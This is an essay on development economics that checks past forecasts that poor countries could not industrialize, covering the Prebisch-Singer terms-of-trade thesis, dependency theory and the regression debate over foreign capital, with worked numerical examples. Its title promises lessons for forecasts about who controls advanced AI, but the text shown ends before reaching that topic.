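# How past predictions that latecomer countries could never industrialize actually fared, and what that implies for forecasts about who controls advanced AI

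## What was predicted, and how to judge whether it came true

From the 1950s on, economists and other social scientists predicted that many poor countries would fail to build modern industry, or would build it and stay poor. The predictions grew out of development economics, which was then a new subject. India, Pakistan, Indonesia, the Philippines and several other countries became independent within about five years of the Second World War, and their governments wanted to know how to escape poverty quickly. Meier and Seers's *Pioneers in Development* (1984), in which ten founders of the field look back on their early work, opens with an account of those years. People had rarely used the phrase "economic development" before the 1940s, and the older university courses in colonial economics had been about keeping trade stable, with little about growth.

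Economists who ask how a country can grow soon ask what stops it, and their answers differed. These are the main families of forecast, with the date of an early or well-known version:

- 1950: exporters of raw materials will fall behind, because the prices of what they sell will drop against the prices of what they buy (Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer).
- 1957: foreign capital will keep poor countries from building an industry of their own (Paul Baran, and in the 1960s Andre Gunder Frank).
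- 1961: countries short of savings will grow only as fast as their capital allows (Paul Rosenstein-Rodan's projections are an example).
- 1950s and 1960s: culture, population growth and weak government will hold countries back, above all in Asia.
- 2007: countries tend to stall at middle income, before they become rich (Indermit Gill and Homi Kharas, who named this the middle-income trap).
- 2020s: a few firms and countries will control the most capable AI systems.

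A latecomer is a country that begins to industrialize after others already dominate world industry. Germany and Russia were latecomers in the nineteenth century, when Britain was far ahead, as were most of Asia, Africa and Latin America after 1945. *The Spread of Modern Industry to the Periphery since 1871* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 2017), a set of country histories, describes two possible effects of open trade on latecomers. Trade may let them import new technology and raw materials and profit from their cheap labour, or it may expose their young factories to rich-country rivals they cannot match.

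The classic argument that latecomers can industrialize comes from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. Karl Marx had written that the industrial country shows the less developed one its own future. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth, because a backward country may develop differently "by the very virtue of its backwardness". Fishlow (2003), in a review of the book, summarizes his argument that such countries find substitutes for what they lack. England could industrialize through free markets. Germany lacked ready capital, so large banks supplied it. Russia was more backward still, so the state had to gather savings and direct them. On this view, a list of what a country lacks is poor evidence that it cannot industrialize, since it may find a substitute for each item.

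But Gerschenkron built his theory mainly on countries that industrialized. Fishlow points out that he treated Austria as a failure but gave failure no central place in the theory, and that the many later failures now seem more important. We cannot use an explanation of how some latecomers industrialized to predict how many others will.

### Industrialization and catching up

Industrialization here means a lasting rise in the share of a country's output, jobs and exports that comes from manufacturing. The measure is share because a poor country's factories can expand quickly while the rest of the economy stays as it was, as O'Rourke and Williamson note of Southeast Europe before 1939. They separate the growth of manufacturing from industrialization, which for them also involves farming and services.

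A country catches up when its income per person rises as a share of income per person in the richest countries. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year in both a rich country and a poor one, the poor country gets richer but does not catch up.

A country can industrialize without catching up. O'Rourke and Williamson note that manufacturing can grow faster in a poor country than in the rich ones while the income gap fails to close. Incomes can also catch up with little industrialization. Chang (2014) gives the case of Equatorial Guinea, a small African country whose income per person grew by 18.6 percent a year from 1995 to 2010, about twice China's rate. Oil drove that growth, and manufacturing contributed very little. A writer who predicts that a country will "stay behind" therefore needs to specify whether it will fail to industrialize or fail to close the income gap.

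### Two ways to measure income

Income per person normally means gross domestic product (the value of everything a country produces in a year) divided by population. Comparing countries requires converting local money into a common unit, and there are two ways to do this.

Suppose the average person in an imaginary country produces 100,000 pesos' worth of goods and services a year. If a dollar costs 100 pesos, income per person at market exchange rates is 1,000 dollars. But food, rent and haircuts are usually cheaper in poor countries. If things that cost 1 dollar in the United States cost 40 pesos there, 100,000 pesos buy what 2,500 dollars would buy in America. Income at purchasing-power parity is then 2,500 international dollars, the unit economists use for this measure. If the peso drops overnight to 200 per dollar, income at market rates halves to 500 dollars, while the parity figure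 stays at 2,500 because people still produce and consume as much as before.

Income measured at purchasing power parity is a better guide to how people live. Market exchange rates still matter because a country pays for foreign machines at those rates.

South Korea went through almost exactly this. In FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Republic of Korea*, a World Bank series republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, income per person fell 41 percent, from 158 dollars in 1960 to 94 dollars in 1961. Over the same year, output per person rose by nearly 4 percent in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*, which leaves out changes in prices and exchange rates. The dollar figure fell because the government had devalued the currency. In FRED's *Price level of Output-side Real GDP at Current Purchasing Power Parities*, Korean prices in dollar terms fell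 by 44 percent between the two years, which accounts for the whole fall in the dollar figure.

So the popular comparison between South Korea and Ghana around 1960, which turns up in a great many books and speeches, has no single answer:

| Income per person | South Korea | Ghana | South Korea as a share of Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, 1960 | 158 | 175 | 91% |
| Market exchange rates, 1961 | 94 | 182 | 52% |
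| Parity, Penn World Table 5.5, 1960 | 883 | 873 | 101% |
| Parity, Maddison Project, 1960 | 1,548 | 2,197 | 70% |

The market figures for Ghana are from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Ghana*. Rodrik's *Getting interventions right*, a study of South Korea and Taiwan, gives figures in 1985 dollars from the Penn World Table, an academic database of incomes adjusted for purchasing power. Brilliant Maps reprints estimates in 2011 dollars from the Maddison Project, a database that goes back centuries for some countries. Because the base years differ, only the shares in the last column can be compared across rows.

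Part of the disagreement comes from method. The Maddison researchers compare prices across countries in 1990 and work backwards using each country's own growth rates, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains, so any error in thirty years of growth statistics affects the 1960 figure. Recent versions of the Penn World Table use price comparisons from several years. For 1950, Ghana's income is 3.5 times South Korea's in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita, 1950 to 2019*, which draws on the Penn World Table, and 1.8 times in the Maddison figures.

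The rougher claim that South Korea was poor in 1960 is safer. Its GDP per person was somewhere near Ghana's, a little above India's (1,200 dollars in the Maddison figures), and far below that of Mexico (4,723) and the United States (18,057). At market exchange rates it was 158 dollars, compared with an average of 1,204 in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for High Income Countries*.

### What kind of claim a forecast makes

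A structural forecast is a prediction based on lasting features of a country or system, such as its trade position, capital or culture. "Ghana will stay poor because it depends on selling cocoa" is structural. "Ghana will grow by 3 percent next year because it grew by 3 percent this year" extends a trend, and "Ghana will grow because the new minister will cut tariffs" depends on a particular decision. All the families of predictions listed above are largely structural, and they seemed convincing because lasting causes would be expected to have lasting effects.

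An author may claim that industrialization is impossible for latecomer countries, unlikely, or impossible unless the system or policy changes. Few authors wrote "never", but readers tend to remember all three claims that way.

Unqualified predictions that industrialization is impossible are the easiest to test, especially when they cover every country in a group. One clear success refutes a prediction of that kind. A forecast about one named country claims less, and its failure is only weak evidence against a theory that covers eighty countries.

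A prediction that industrialization is "unlikely" is harder to refute than a prediction that it is impossible, because it has to be judged against all the countries it covers, including those that failed. Suppose an author gives each of twenty poor countries a 5 percent chance of industrializing within a generation, and suppose their fates are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, so a single success doesn't refute the forecast. Four successes would be stronger evidence against it, since four or more would occur less than 2 percent of the time if the 5 percent were right. In practice the fates of countries are not independent, because a boom in world trade, for example, helps many at once, so even four successes would be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

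An "impossible unless" forecast is one in which a country cannot industrialize without a particular change. The forecast was wrong if the country industrializes without that change. It is not contradicted if the country industrializes after the change, or if the change comes and no industry follows, since the change was described as necessary, not sufficient. If the condition is too loose, any success can be counted as a "change of system" after the event. "Unless the state takes over the banks" can be checked, but "unless the structure is transformed" may mean almost anything, and a forecast that vague deserves less credit even when nothing has contradicted it.

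### Four questions for every forecast

Later recollections are unreliable evidence of what people predicted. In *The Great Forgetting*, the economist Scott Sumner recalls that experts widely assumed South Korea would stay poor because it had too many people and too few natural resources, but he names none of them. He also quotes a ranking that puts South Korea in the early 1960s below Haiti, Ethiopia and Yemen and about 40 percent below India. The Maddison figures for 1960 do put it below Haiti, but level with Yemen, well above India and at more than twice the income of Ethiopia. Sumner may well be right about the mood of the time, but that doesn't show what any particular person forecast, so it is fairer to judge each author by what he or she wrote. The main questions are which countries the prediction covered, what outcome it described, by what date, and under what condition.

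Whether a forecast failed can depend entirely on which countries it is taken to cover. O'Rourke and Williamson place nineteenth-century Italy outside the industrial core, and the chapter on Italy in their book concludes that it had joined the core by the 1930s at the latest. If Italy counts as a country outside the core, the claim that no such country can industrialize was false before most of these forecasts were made, but if Italy is excluded, the claim was still open in 1950.

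Judging the outcome takes the same care, as an invented example shows. In 1960 a country gets 10 percent of its output, 8 percent of its jobs and 5 percent of its exports from manufacturing, and its income per person is 2,000 dollars, against 20,000 in the richest countries. Forty years later manufacturing provides 28 percent of output, 22 percent of jobs and 70 percent of exports. Income per person has doubled to 4,000 dollars, but it has also doubled in the richest countries, to 40,000. An economist who predicted in 1960 that the country would never have an industry of its own and would remain a tenth as rich as the leaders was wrong about industry and right about income. To reach even half the leaders' income by 2000, the country's income per person would have had to grow by about 5.9 percent a year instead of 1.7.

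Forecasts often give no date, so whether they came true can depend on when someone checks. In the Maddison figures that Brilliant Maps reprints, Equatorial Guinea's income per person was 2,474 dollars in 1990, 42,038 in 2010 and 23,300 in 2020. A 1990 prediction that the country would never be rich would have looked wrong in 2010 and much less wrong in 2020. Where an author gave no date, the verdict has to include one ("not by 2026"), and it stays provisional.

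The German-born economist Kurt Mandelbaum did answer the questions in his 1947 book on the industrialization of backward areas, which Meier and Seers's collection describes. The book used Eastern and Southeastern Europe as its example but was about densely populated poor countries in general. He saw them as caught in a circle of too many people on the land, too little demand for factory goods and too little capital to build factories. He modelled how industry could bring full employment in about one generation if the state stepped in, redistributed income so that people could buy more, and enforced saving. This was more a plan than a prediction, but a reader can check every part of it against events and could not fairly remember it as a claim that such countries could never industrialize.

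## The prediction that exporters of raw materials would fall behind

Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist working for the United Nations, also wrote to recommend a policy, but he started from a table of prices. He argued against an old division of labour in which Latin America supplied food and ore to the industrial countries and bought their manufactured goods. Defenders of this arrangement held that Latin America did not need factories, because better machinery in Britain or the United States would make manufactured goods cheaper for all buyers. In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, Prebisch (1950) called this reasoning sound in theory but said that the facts had disproved its assumption about how the gains spread.

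Prebisch's evidence was the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. If the price of coffee falls by a tenth while tractors cost the same as before, the terms of trade of a country that sells coffee and buys tractors fall by a tenth. Prebisch used British import prices for raw materials and British export prices for manufactures. With 1876–80 set at 100, the price of raw materials relative to manufactures was about 86 shortly before the First World War and 64 in 1936–38.

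Hans Singer, an economist who also worked at the UN, made much the same case in a May 1950 article. Toye and Toye point out in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* that the English version of Prebisch's report came out the same month. Economists now use the name Prebisch-Singer hypothesis for the claim that raw materials lose value relative to manufactured goods over the long run.

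### Why prices and demand might both turn against raw materials

The claim contradicted what economists had generally believed for a century. Ricardo and Mill had expected population growth on limited land to make raw materials more expensive relative to manufactures, and Keynes still held a version of this view around 1920. Grilli and Yang (1988) recount this history in *Primary Commodity Prices, Manufactured Goods Prices, and the Terms of Trade* before testing the claim.

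Prebisch illustrated his view with an invented example. Output per worker rises by 20 percent in farming and by 60 percent in industry, and each contributes half of the finished product. If prices fell in line with costs, both groups could buy 140 finished goods, up from 100. If instead incomes rise by 80 percent in industry, more than productivity, and by only 20 percent in farming, farm producers can buy 112 finished goods and industrial producers 168. Both are better off than before, but industry has kept all of its own productivity gain and taken part of farming's.

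He thought incomes in industry could grow faster than productivity because of how booms and slumps work. In a boom, raw-material prices rise faster than the prices of manufactured goods, since farms and mines take longer to raise output. Firms in the centre (the rich industrial countries) compete for workers, unions demand higher pay, and wages go up. Those wages do not fall in the slump, so the pressure to cut costs moves to the periphery, the countries that supply the materials. Workers there are too poorly organized to resist. Raw-material prices therefore fall in the slump by more than they gained in the boom, and the gap widens with every cycle.

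Singer put more weight on demand. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials (summarized in Keller 2026, *Terms of Trade and North-South Relations*). The title of Singer's paper, "The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries", also referred to foreign capital, which dependency theorists later made central to their case.

### What slow demand does to growth

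The income elasticity of demand for a product is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. If incomes go up by 10 percent and people buy 8 percent more coffee, the elasticity is 0.8. A product with an elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of people's income as incomes rise.

Suppose that a country in the periphery pays for all its imports with its exports and that its terms of trade do not change. Its exports grow at the centre's growth rate times the centre's elasticity of demand for them. Its imports grow at its own growth rate times its own elasticity of demand for imports. Exports and imports have to grow equally fast, so:

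periphery growth ÷ centre growth = elasticity of demand for the periphery's exports ÷ elasticity of its demand for imports

Suppose a peripheral country's exports have an income elasticity of 0.8, its imports have one of 1.3, and the centre grows by 3 percent a year. The country's exports then grow by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 percent a year. To keep imports from growing faster than exports, its economy can grow by only 2.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.8 percent. If it grew by 3 percent like the centre, its imports would grow by 3.9 percent and it would run out of foreign currency unless it borrowed the difference. After fifty years, the centre's economy is 4.4 times its original size and the periphery's is 2.5 times. If the periphery's population grows by 2 percent a year, its average income falls.

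No price falls in this example, so a country could fall behind even if the Prebisch-Singer hypothesis about prices were wrong. The formula also implies that the country could grow faster by changing what it exports. If half of its exports became manufactures with an elasticity of 1.5, the average elasticity of its exports would be 1.15 and it could grow by about 2.7 percent.

### What the price series show

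Most of the research since 1950 has been about prices. Grilli and Yang, two World Bank economists, built a price index of 24 raw materials other than fuel and divided it by a UN index of the export prices of manufactured goods. From 1900 to 1986 the ratio fell by about 0.6 percent a year, or 40 percent in total. With fuels included, it fell by 0.5 percent a year. Prebisch's own data imply a fall of 0.95 percent a year, so he was right that the relative prices of raw materials were falling but overstated how fast. In the example above, a price decline of 0.6 percent a year would cut the country's growth from 1.8 to about 1.4 percent, if lower prices did not increase sales.

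The average covers very different products. These are Grilli and Yang's trends against manufactured goods, with the total change that each trend implies over the 86 years:

| Raw materials | Trend per year | Implied change, 1900–1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Metals | −0.8% | −51% |
| Farm products other than food (rubber, cotton, jute, wool) | −0.8% | −50% |
| Food other than coffee, cocoa and tea | −0.5% | −37% |
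| Coffee, cocoa and tea | +0.6% | +72% |

Synthetic substitutes made from oil pushed down the prices of natural rubber and fibres from the mid-1950s. Metal prices fell by 1.7 percent a year until about 1941 and then rose by 0.5 percent a year, which Grilli and Yang attributed partly to the market power of a few multinational companies. A forecast that treated Ghana's cocoa and Malaya's rubber alike would have been wrong about one of them.

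One objection to the measured decline is that an index of export prices records much of the improvement in manufactured goods as a price rise. A tractor built in 1986, for example, does far more than one built in 1900. *Primary Commodity Prices* cites work by the economists Kravis and Lipsey attributing about a quarter of the rise in American machinery prices between 1953 and 1976 to better quality. Prices of manufactured goods as a whole rose by about 2.5 percent a year from 1900 to 1986. If a quarter of that was improvement, the correction would be about 0.6 percent a year, which is the entire measured decline. Grilli and Yang reply that machinery improves faster than most goods, so the true correction should be smaller. According to *Quality Change and other Influences on Measures of Export Prices*, the treatment of quality affects the measured trend more than the choice of countries or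 base year does.

The choice of dates also affects the result. Grilli and Yang looked for a break in the trend at 1921, 1932 and 1945, the low points of the series, and found no clear one. Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2016), in *Long-Run Commodity Prices, Economic Growth and Interest Rates*, did find breaks in a new index covering 1650 to 2010. The index falls over the whole period, and they divide the fall into four stretches, the last starting in 1947, that mostly get steeper over time. Winkelried (2015), in *Unit roots, flexible trends and the Prebisch-Singer hypothesis*, let the trend bend smoothly so that a boom lasting decades would not be mistaken for a permanent change of direction. He found relatively little support for a lasting decline.

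Such booms are common. Jacks's *From boom to bust* (2024) counts three complete cycles in the prices of 42 commodities since 1850. The latest began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its low point in 2023. A study that starts in a boom year and ends in a slump will find a steeper fall than one that does the reverse. Harvey and colleagues find a decline even though their series ends in the peak year. Jacks finds that prices have risen 0.28 percent a year since 1900 and 0.53 percent a year since 1950, after adjusting for general inflation. But he does not compare raw materials with manufactures, and his index includes oil, so his result does not directly contradict that of Harvey and colleagues.

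Keller's study, the most recent, covers nearly all recorded trade in goods from 1962 to 2025. Farm prices rose slightly more than the prices of manufactures, mining prices slightly less, and fuel prices several times as much. Keller warns that the trend depends heavily on the period and does not claim that the result settles whether Prebisch and Singer were right. Still, someone who extended Prebisch's rate of decline from 1962 to 2025 would have expected raw materials to lose about 45 percent of their value relative to manufactures, but farm products as a group lost none.

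### From prices to stagnation

A fall in a country's terms of trade makes it poorer only if it doesn't export enough extra to make up for the fall. Grilli and Yang calculate that between 1955 and 1983 the prices of the non-fuel raw materials that developing countries exported fell by 0.4 percent a year relative to manufactures, but the quantity sold grew by 3.2 percent a year. The exports could therefore buy 2.8 percent more manufactured goods each year.

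Exports had driven Latin American growth before the Depression, but Prebisch saw no reason to think they would do so again to the same extent, "except under very exceptional circumstances". The quantity of manufactures that the world's raw-material exports could buy grew by 4.5 percent a year from 1900 to 1913, by only 0.4 percent a year between the wars, when Prebisch was forming his views, and by 4.2 percent a year from 1955 to 1983. For the world as a whole, growth had returned to nearly its 1900–1913 rate, so Prebisch was wrong on this point.

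The argument about demand did better. By Keller's figures, the volume of farm, fuel and mining exports has grown roughly in step with world output since 1962. That suggests an elasticity closer to 1 than to the 0.8 in the example, though falling tariffs and shipping costs also affected trade. Exports of manufactures rose from 6 to 16 percent of world output over the same years. With an export elasticity of 1 and an import elasticity of 1.3, a raw-material exporter can grow by 2.3 percent a year when the centre grows by 3, so it gets richer but still falls behind.

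Oil exporters are a useful test because they escaped the price problem. In 1973 and 1979 members of the oil exporters' organization, OPEC, took control of prices from the Western oil companies, and fuel has been far more expensive relative to manufactures ever since. If poor terms of trade were the main thing keeping raw-material exporters from industrializing, the Middle East and North Africa should have built a great deal of industry. Yet in Keller's data the region has imported more manufactures than it has exported throughout, with a deficit of about 9 percent of its output. One explanation is Dutch disease, in which oil income draws investment into oil and pushes up a country's exchange rate, making its other exports too expensive to sell.

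Keller nonetheless estimates that if farm prices had followed fuel prices since 1962, and Latin America had invested the whole gain at home, its income per person would now be about 34,000 euros instead of 15,000 (at purchasing-power parity). The figure is better read as an upper limit, because the simulation assumes that governments would have spent all the proceeds well and, as Keller acknowledges, that buyers would have bought just as much food at those prices.

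### Who moved into manufactures

Grilli and Yang estimate that manufactured goods made up 3.7 percent of developing countries' exports in 1899 and 21.1 percent in 1979. By then, a fall in raw-material prices improved South Korea's terms of trade, as it would for any industrial country that imports its raw materials. Southeast Asian countries' terms of trade were becoming less sensitive to raw-material prices, while Africa's were becoming more sensitive. A 10 percent fall in those prices lowered Africa's terms of trade by about 4 percent over 1955–83, and by 5.5 percent when the calculation starts in 1965.

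The division has lasted. East Asia is now the largest net exporter of manufactures, with a surplus equal to 2.2 percent of world output. South and Southeast Asia have been net exporters since the late 1990s, with Vietnam and Bangladesh among the successes. Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa have been net importers throughout the period Keller covers.

Counting countries gives a gloomier picture than counting exports. *The State of Commodity Dependence 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, classes a country as commodity-dependent when raw materials, including fuel, make up more than 60 percent of its goods exports by value. In 2021–23, 95 of the 143 developing economies were dependent. Worldwide, including rich countries, the number fell from 106 to 103 in about a decade. Ninety-nine countries were dependent throughout, so seven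 stopped being dependent and four became so.

Prebisch wrote that industrialization was the only way for Latin America to get the full benefit of technical progress, and that it should keep exporting raw materials to pay for machinery. He never wrote that the region could not industrialize. His was an "impossible unless" forecast, and South Korea and Taiwan are not evidence against it, because they did build industry. A better counterexample would be a poor country that caught up by selling raw materials. Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Iceland are all rich and commodity-dependent by UNCTAD's measure, which rules out any general law that raw materials keep a country poor. But Australia and New Zealand were already rich in 1950, so they show little about latecomers.

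In the early 1980s Prebisch reviewed his own record in "Five Stages in My Thinking on Development", a chapter of Meier and Seers's collection. He recalled that he had believed in orthodox economics until the Depression changed his mind. His proposals of around 1950, he wrote, were partly meant to justify a policy that the larger Latin American countries were already following. By the 1960s he was criticizing how they followed it, because governments protected their factories with very high tariffs and did little to help them export. In terms of the formula, they were holding down imports and neglecting the demand for their exports.

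The countries that still fit his forecast are those that never made the change. More than 80 percent of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, depend on commodities, more often from mining than from farming or energy. Most of these countries are in Africa. Their poverty does not prove that he was right about the mechanism, since a country may export little besides copper because it is poor. But they are still exposed to the price swings he described. Africa's yearly earnings from raw materials fell by more than 25 billion dollars between 2012–14 and 2021–23, mainly because Nigeria, Angola and Algeria earned less from energy.

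## The prediction that foreign capital would block industrialization

By the 1960s Brazil, Argentina and Mexico had many of the factories that Prebisch had called for, and foreign companies owned a good share of the most modern ones. Dependency theorists, a loose group of mainly Latin American and Marxist writers, did not think this was a way out of poverty. Like Prebisch, they divided the world into a centre and a periphery, but while he had looked mainly at the prices of goods traded between them, they looked at who owned the periphery's industry, where its profits went and which local people gained.

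### How foreign capital would do the damage

Paul Baran, an economist at Stanford University, set out the argument in *The Political Economy of Growth* (1957). He began with the economic surplus, roughly the part of a country's output left after its people have met their basic needs. A country can build industry only if someone invests that surplus in new equipment at home. Baran argued that in poor countries foreign owners took much of it abroad as profit, while landlords and merchants spent much of the rest on luxuries.

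According to *Beyond the Stereotype* (Kvangraven, 2020), a defence of dependency theory, he also argued that foreign firms tended to control poor countries' domestic markets, so these countries went straight to monopoly and missed the competitive stage of capitalism that Marx had studied. A monopolist can profit by keeping prices high, so it has less reason than a competing firm to build more or better factories.

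A foreign company that builds a factory for 100 million dollars, earns 15 million a year and sends 12 million of that home will have taken out 108 million after nine years, more than it brought in. Andre Gunder Frank, a German-born economist who trained in Chicago and moved to Latin America in 1962, made a calculation of this kind for Brazil and for Latin America as a whole, and concluded that both were sending more capital to the United States than they received. But such a calculation leaves out the factory's wages, taxes and output, as well as what would have happened without the foreign company. The country loses 12 million a year if local investors would have built the same factory, but if nobody would have built it, the 12 million is what the country pays to have one.

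Frank thought that contact with the centre had produced poverty, which was not an early stage that every country passes through. He also thought that local investors would usually have done better than foreign ones. In *The Development of Underdevelopment*, Frank (1966) described a structure of metropolis and satellite repeated inside each poor country. São Paulo drew capital from the rest of Brazil, and the rich countries drew it from São Paulo. In *Capitalism and Underdevelopment in Latin America*, Frank (1967) argued that the metropolis took the satellite's surplus, that the gap between them widened, and that this structure outlasted colonial rule, free trade and everything that came after, which he called "continuity in change".

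Dependency theorists argued that the landowners, merchants and industrialists who dominated politics in poor countries often profited from foreign business. The theorists therefore expected governments that depended on these groups not to tax or exclude the companies the groups supplied, managed or sold to.

Samir Amin, an Egyptian economist, and Arghiri Emmanuel, a Greek one, argued that a poor country could lose value through the prices of its exports as well as through profits, even if its factories had no foreign owners. They called this unequal exchange. In a simple example, two shirt factories have identical machines, one in a rich country and one in a poor country. Each worker makes 20 shirts a day and uses 20 dollars' worth of cloth and machine time. The daily wage is 20 dollars in the rich country and 2 dollars in the poor one, and both owners add a profit of 10 percent to their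 costs. A shirt from the rich country sells for 2.20 dollars and a shirt from the poor country for 1.21. Buyers in the rich country save 99 cents on work that is just as productive, and Amin would count that as a transfer from the poor country. The same price gap gives buyers a reason to choose the poor country's shirts, and several Asian countries later used this advantage to win export markets.

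The last step in the argument concerned a foreign-owned plant's effect on the rest of the economy. If the plant bought its machines from its parent company and sent its profits abroad, few local suppliers would grow up around it, and industry would remain a modern enclave in a poor country.

### From "only" to "unlikely"

These writers agreed on much of the mechanism but disagreed about what would follow from it. Frank's forecast was the strongest. In 1966 he wrote that development in poor countries "can now occur only independently of most of these relations", meaning their ties to the centre. He applied this to São Paulo, which had the largest concentration of industry in Latin America. Most of that industry was built up during the two world wars and the Depression, when Brazil's links with the centre were weak. Frank asked whether it could break Brazil out of the pattern and wrote, "I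 believe that the answer is no." He thought it was destined to "limited or underdeveloped development" for as long as the existing economic, political and social framework lasted.

Theotonio dos Santos, a Brazilian who had been Frank's student, was more careful. *The Structure of Dependence* (Dos Santos, 1970) held that Latin America's dependence could not be overcome "without a qualitative change" in its internal structures and external relations. This is an "impossible unless" forecast with a loose condition. Marini, another of Frank's Brazilian students, made a stronger claim. *Dialectics of Dependency* (Marini, 2021), a translation of an essay from the early 1970s, held that the Latin American economies "will never be able to develop in the same way" as the advanced capitalist ones. Read literally, this does not rule out their becoming rich, since Germany became rich and Gerschenkron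 had already shown that it developed differently from Britain.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a Brazilian sociologist who became his country's president in 1995, thought that the strong version was simply mistaken. He and the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto had published a book on dependency in 1969. Cardoso, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America*, an essay of 1972 with the same title, dismissed Frank's phrase "the development of underdevelopment" as a play on words that was not helpful. His evidence was a change in what American companies were buying:

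| Manufacturing as a share of US direct investment | 1929 | 1950 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 25% | 45% | 64% |
| Brazil | 24% | 44% | 69% |
| Mexico | 1% | 32% | 68% |
| Other Latin American countries | 4% | 7% | 14% |

Earlier foreign investors dug copper or grew bananas for customers in rich countries and did not care whether local people could afford anything. Volkswagen and General Electric made goods in Latin America to sell there, so they needed some local prosperity. Cardoso concluded that dependency, monopoly capitalism and development "are not contradictory terms".

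He expected industrialization of a limited and unpleasant kind. The machines and technology would still come from the centre, above all the United States, and companies would take their profits out as payments for licences, patents and royalties. Part of the local business class would become a "junior partner" of foreign firms, and some of the middle class and the better-paid workers would side with that class. The poorer regions would serve as internal colonies that kept wages down. He named Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and India as countries where he expected this, and warned that most of the Third World was not necessarily part of the process.

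Cardoso's figures also weaken the usual defence of foreign companies, that they bring capital to countries that lack it. Between 1957 and 1965, only 17 percent of the money that American companies invested in their Latin American businesses came from the United States. Another 59 percent came from those businesses' own profits and depreciation funds, and the rest came from local or third-country sources.

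Peter Evans, an American sociologist, developed this weaker forecast most fully in *Dependent Development* (1979), a study of Brazil. He described an alliance of multinational companies, the Brazilian state and large local firms that built real industry but left most Brazilians out of the gains. The forecast did well. Brazil's economy was growing by roughly a tenth a year when Cardoso wrote, and by the late 1980s manufacturing supplied about 31 percent of its output. Frank was wrong about Brazilian industry and closer on incomes, but "limited or underdeveloped development" is so broad that it would fit almost any result short of great wealth.

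### Testing foreign investment across many countries

Case studies of Brazil could not settle whether foreign capital slowed growth in general. Sanjaya Lall, an economist at Oxford, argued in 1975 that "dependence" was a useful idea only if it identified features that were unique to poor countries and did harm. Foreign ownership does not meet the first condition, since rich countries had it too. By Cardoso's figures, American companies had 19.5 billion dollars invested in Canada in 1968 and 13 billion in all of Latin America, which had more than ten times as many people.

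The American sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn tested the second half in 1975. He used regression, which estimates how much growth differs between countries when one factor differs and the others are the same. He found that countries that relied more on foreign investment and foreign debt had grown more slowly between 1950 and 1970 and had more unequal incomes. *Transnational Corporations and Underdevelopment* (1985), which he wrote with the Swiss sociologist Volker Bornschier, extended the work to about a hundred countries. It separated the flow of foreign investment, the new money arriving over a few years, from the stock, everything foreigners already own. A larger flow was associated with faster growth, and a larger stock with slower growth. They concluded that foreign capital briefly boosts a country's growth and then holds it back, which is close to what Baran would have expected.

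In 1992 Glenn Firebaugh, another American sociologist, showed that the same pair of results would appear even if foreign capital only helped growth. He argued that economic growth should depend on how fast the stock of capital is growing, which is the flow divided by the stock. If two countries receive the same flow, the one with the larger stock therefore has the lower rate.

Four imaginary economies are the same size. Each would grow 2 percent a year without foreign capital and gains 0.1 percentage points of growth for every 1 percent increase in its foreign capital.

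| Country | Stock of foreign capital | New investment per year | Growth rate of foreign capital | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10% | 3.0% |
| B | 200 | 10 | 5% | 2.5% |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4.0% |
| D | 200 | 20 | 10% | 3.0% |

All four grow faster than they would have grown without foreign capital. In the regression that Bornschier and Chase-Dunn ran, with flow and stock as separate factors, doubling the flow from 10 to 20 raises growth by 0.75 points on average, and doubling the stock from 100 to 200 lowers it by 0.75 points. The stock's coefficient is negative only because the regression holds the flow constant, and a country with twice the stock needs twice the flow to expand that stock at the same rate.

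The apparent long-run damage has the same source. If country A keeps receiving 10 a year, its stock of foreign capital reaches 200 after ten years, ignoring wear and tear. That stock is then growing by 5 percent a year instead of 10, and the country's economic growth has slowed from 3 to 2.5 percent. A researcher would see an early gain and a later slowdown, but the country is still growing faster than 2 percent and is richer every year than it would have been without foreign investors.

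Firebaugh then used the rate of investment itself, for foreign and for domestic capital. Both were associated with faster growth, but foreign capital added less than domestic capital. He suggested that foreign companies pay less tax, reinvest less of their profits, buy less from local suppliers and do less to train local entrepreneurs. These are milder versions of Baran's complaints. A poor country loses something if foreign investment replaces local investment, but not if it adds to it.

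William Dixon and Terry Boswell replied in 1996, accepting the arithmetic but proposing a measure it did not affect, foreign capital as a share of the whole economy. After accounting for the rate of investment, they still found slower growth where the foreign share was larger, which Firebaugh also disputed. Jeffrey Kentor (1998), who followed countries over half a century from 1940, found slower growth where dependence on foreign capital was high. Indra de Soysa and John Oneal (1999) found that foreign investment raised growth more per dollar than domestic investment did, and that it also encouraged domestic investment. In 2003, Kentor and Boswell examined where a country's foreign capital came from instead of how much it had, and reported that growth suffered when one foreign country supplied most of it.

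When researchers disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative, the effect is probably small or varies a lot between countries. Either possibility is hard to reconcile with a theory in which foreign capital is the main reason poor countries stay poor. Some of the disagreement may also arise because companies prefer to invest in economies they expect to grow.

Singapore is hard to reconcile with the strong forecast. Its government invited multinational companies in and let them dominate its export industries. In 1989 manufacturing made up 26 percent of its output, against 17 percent in the United States, and its income per person was more than four times Brazil's.

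### Bill Warren's opposite forecast

Warren, a British Marxist, attacked dependency theory from within the left. In a 1973 article and in *Imperialism: Pioneer of Capitalism*, published posthumously in 1980, he returned to Marx's original view that imperialism's historical role was to spread capitalism, and argued that it was doing so. He claimed that factories were multiplying across the Third World, that independent governments were bargaining successfully with foreign companies, and that the new national capitalisms would eventually bring down imperialism.

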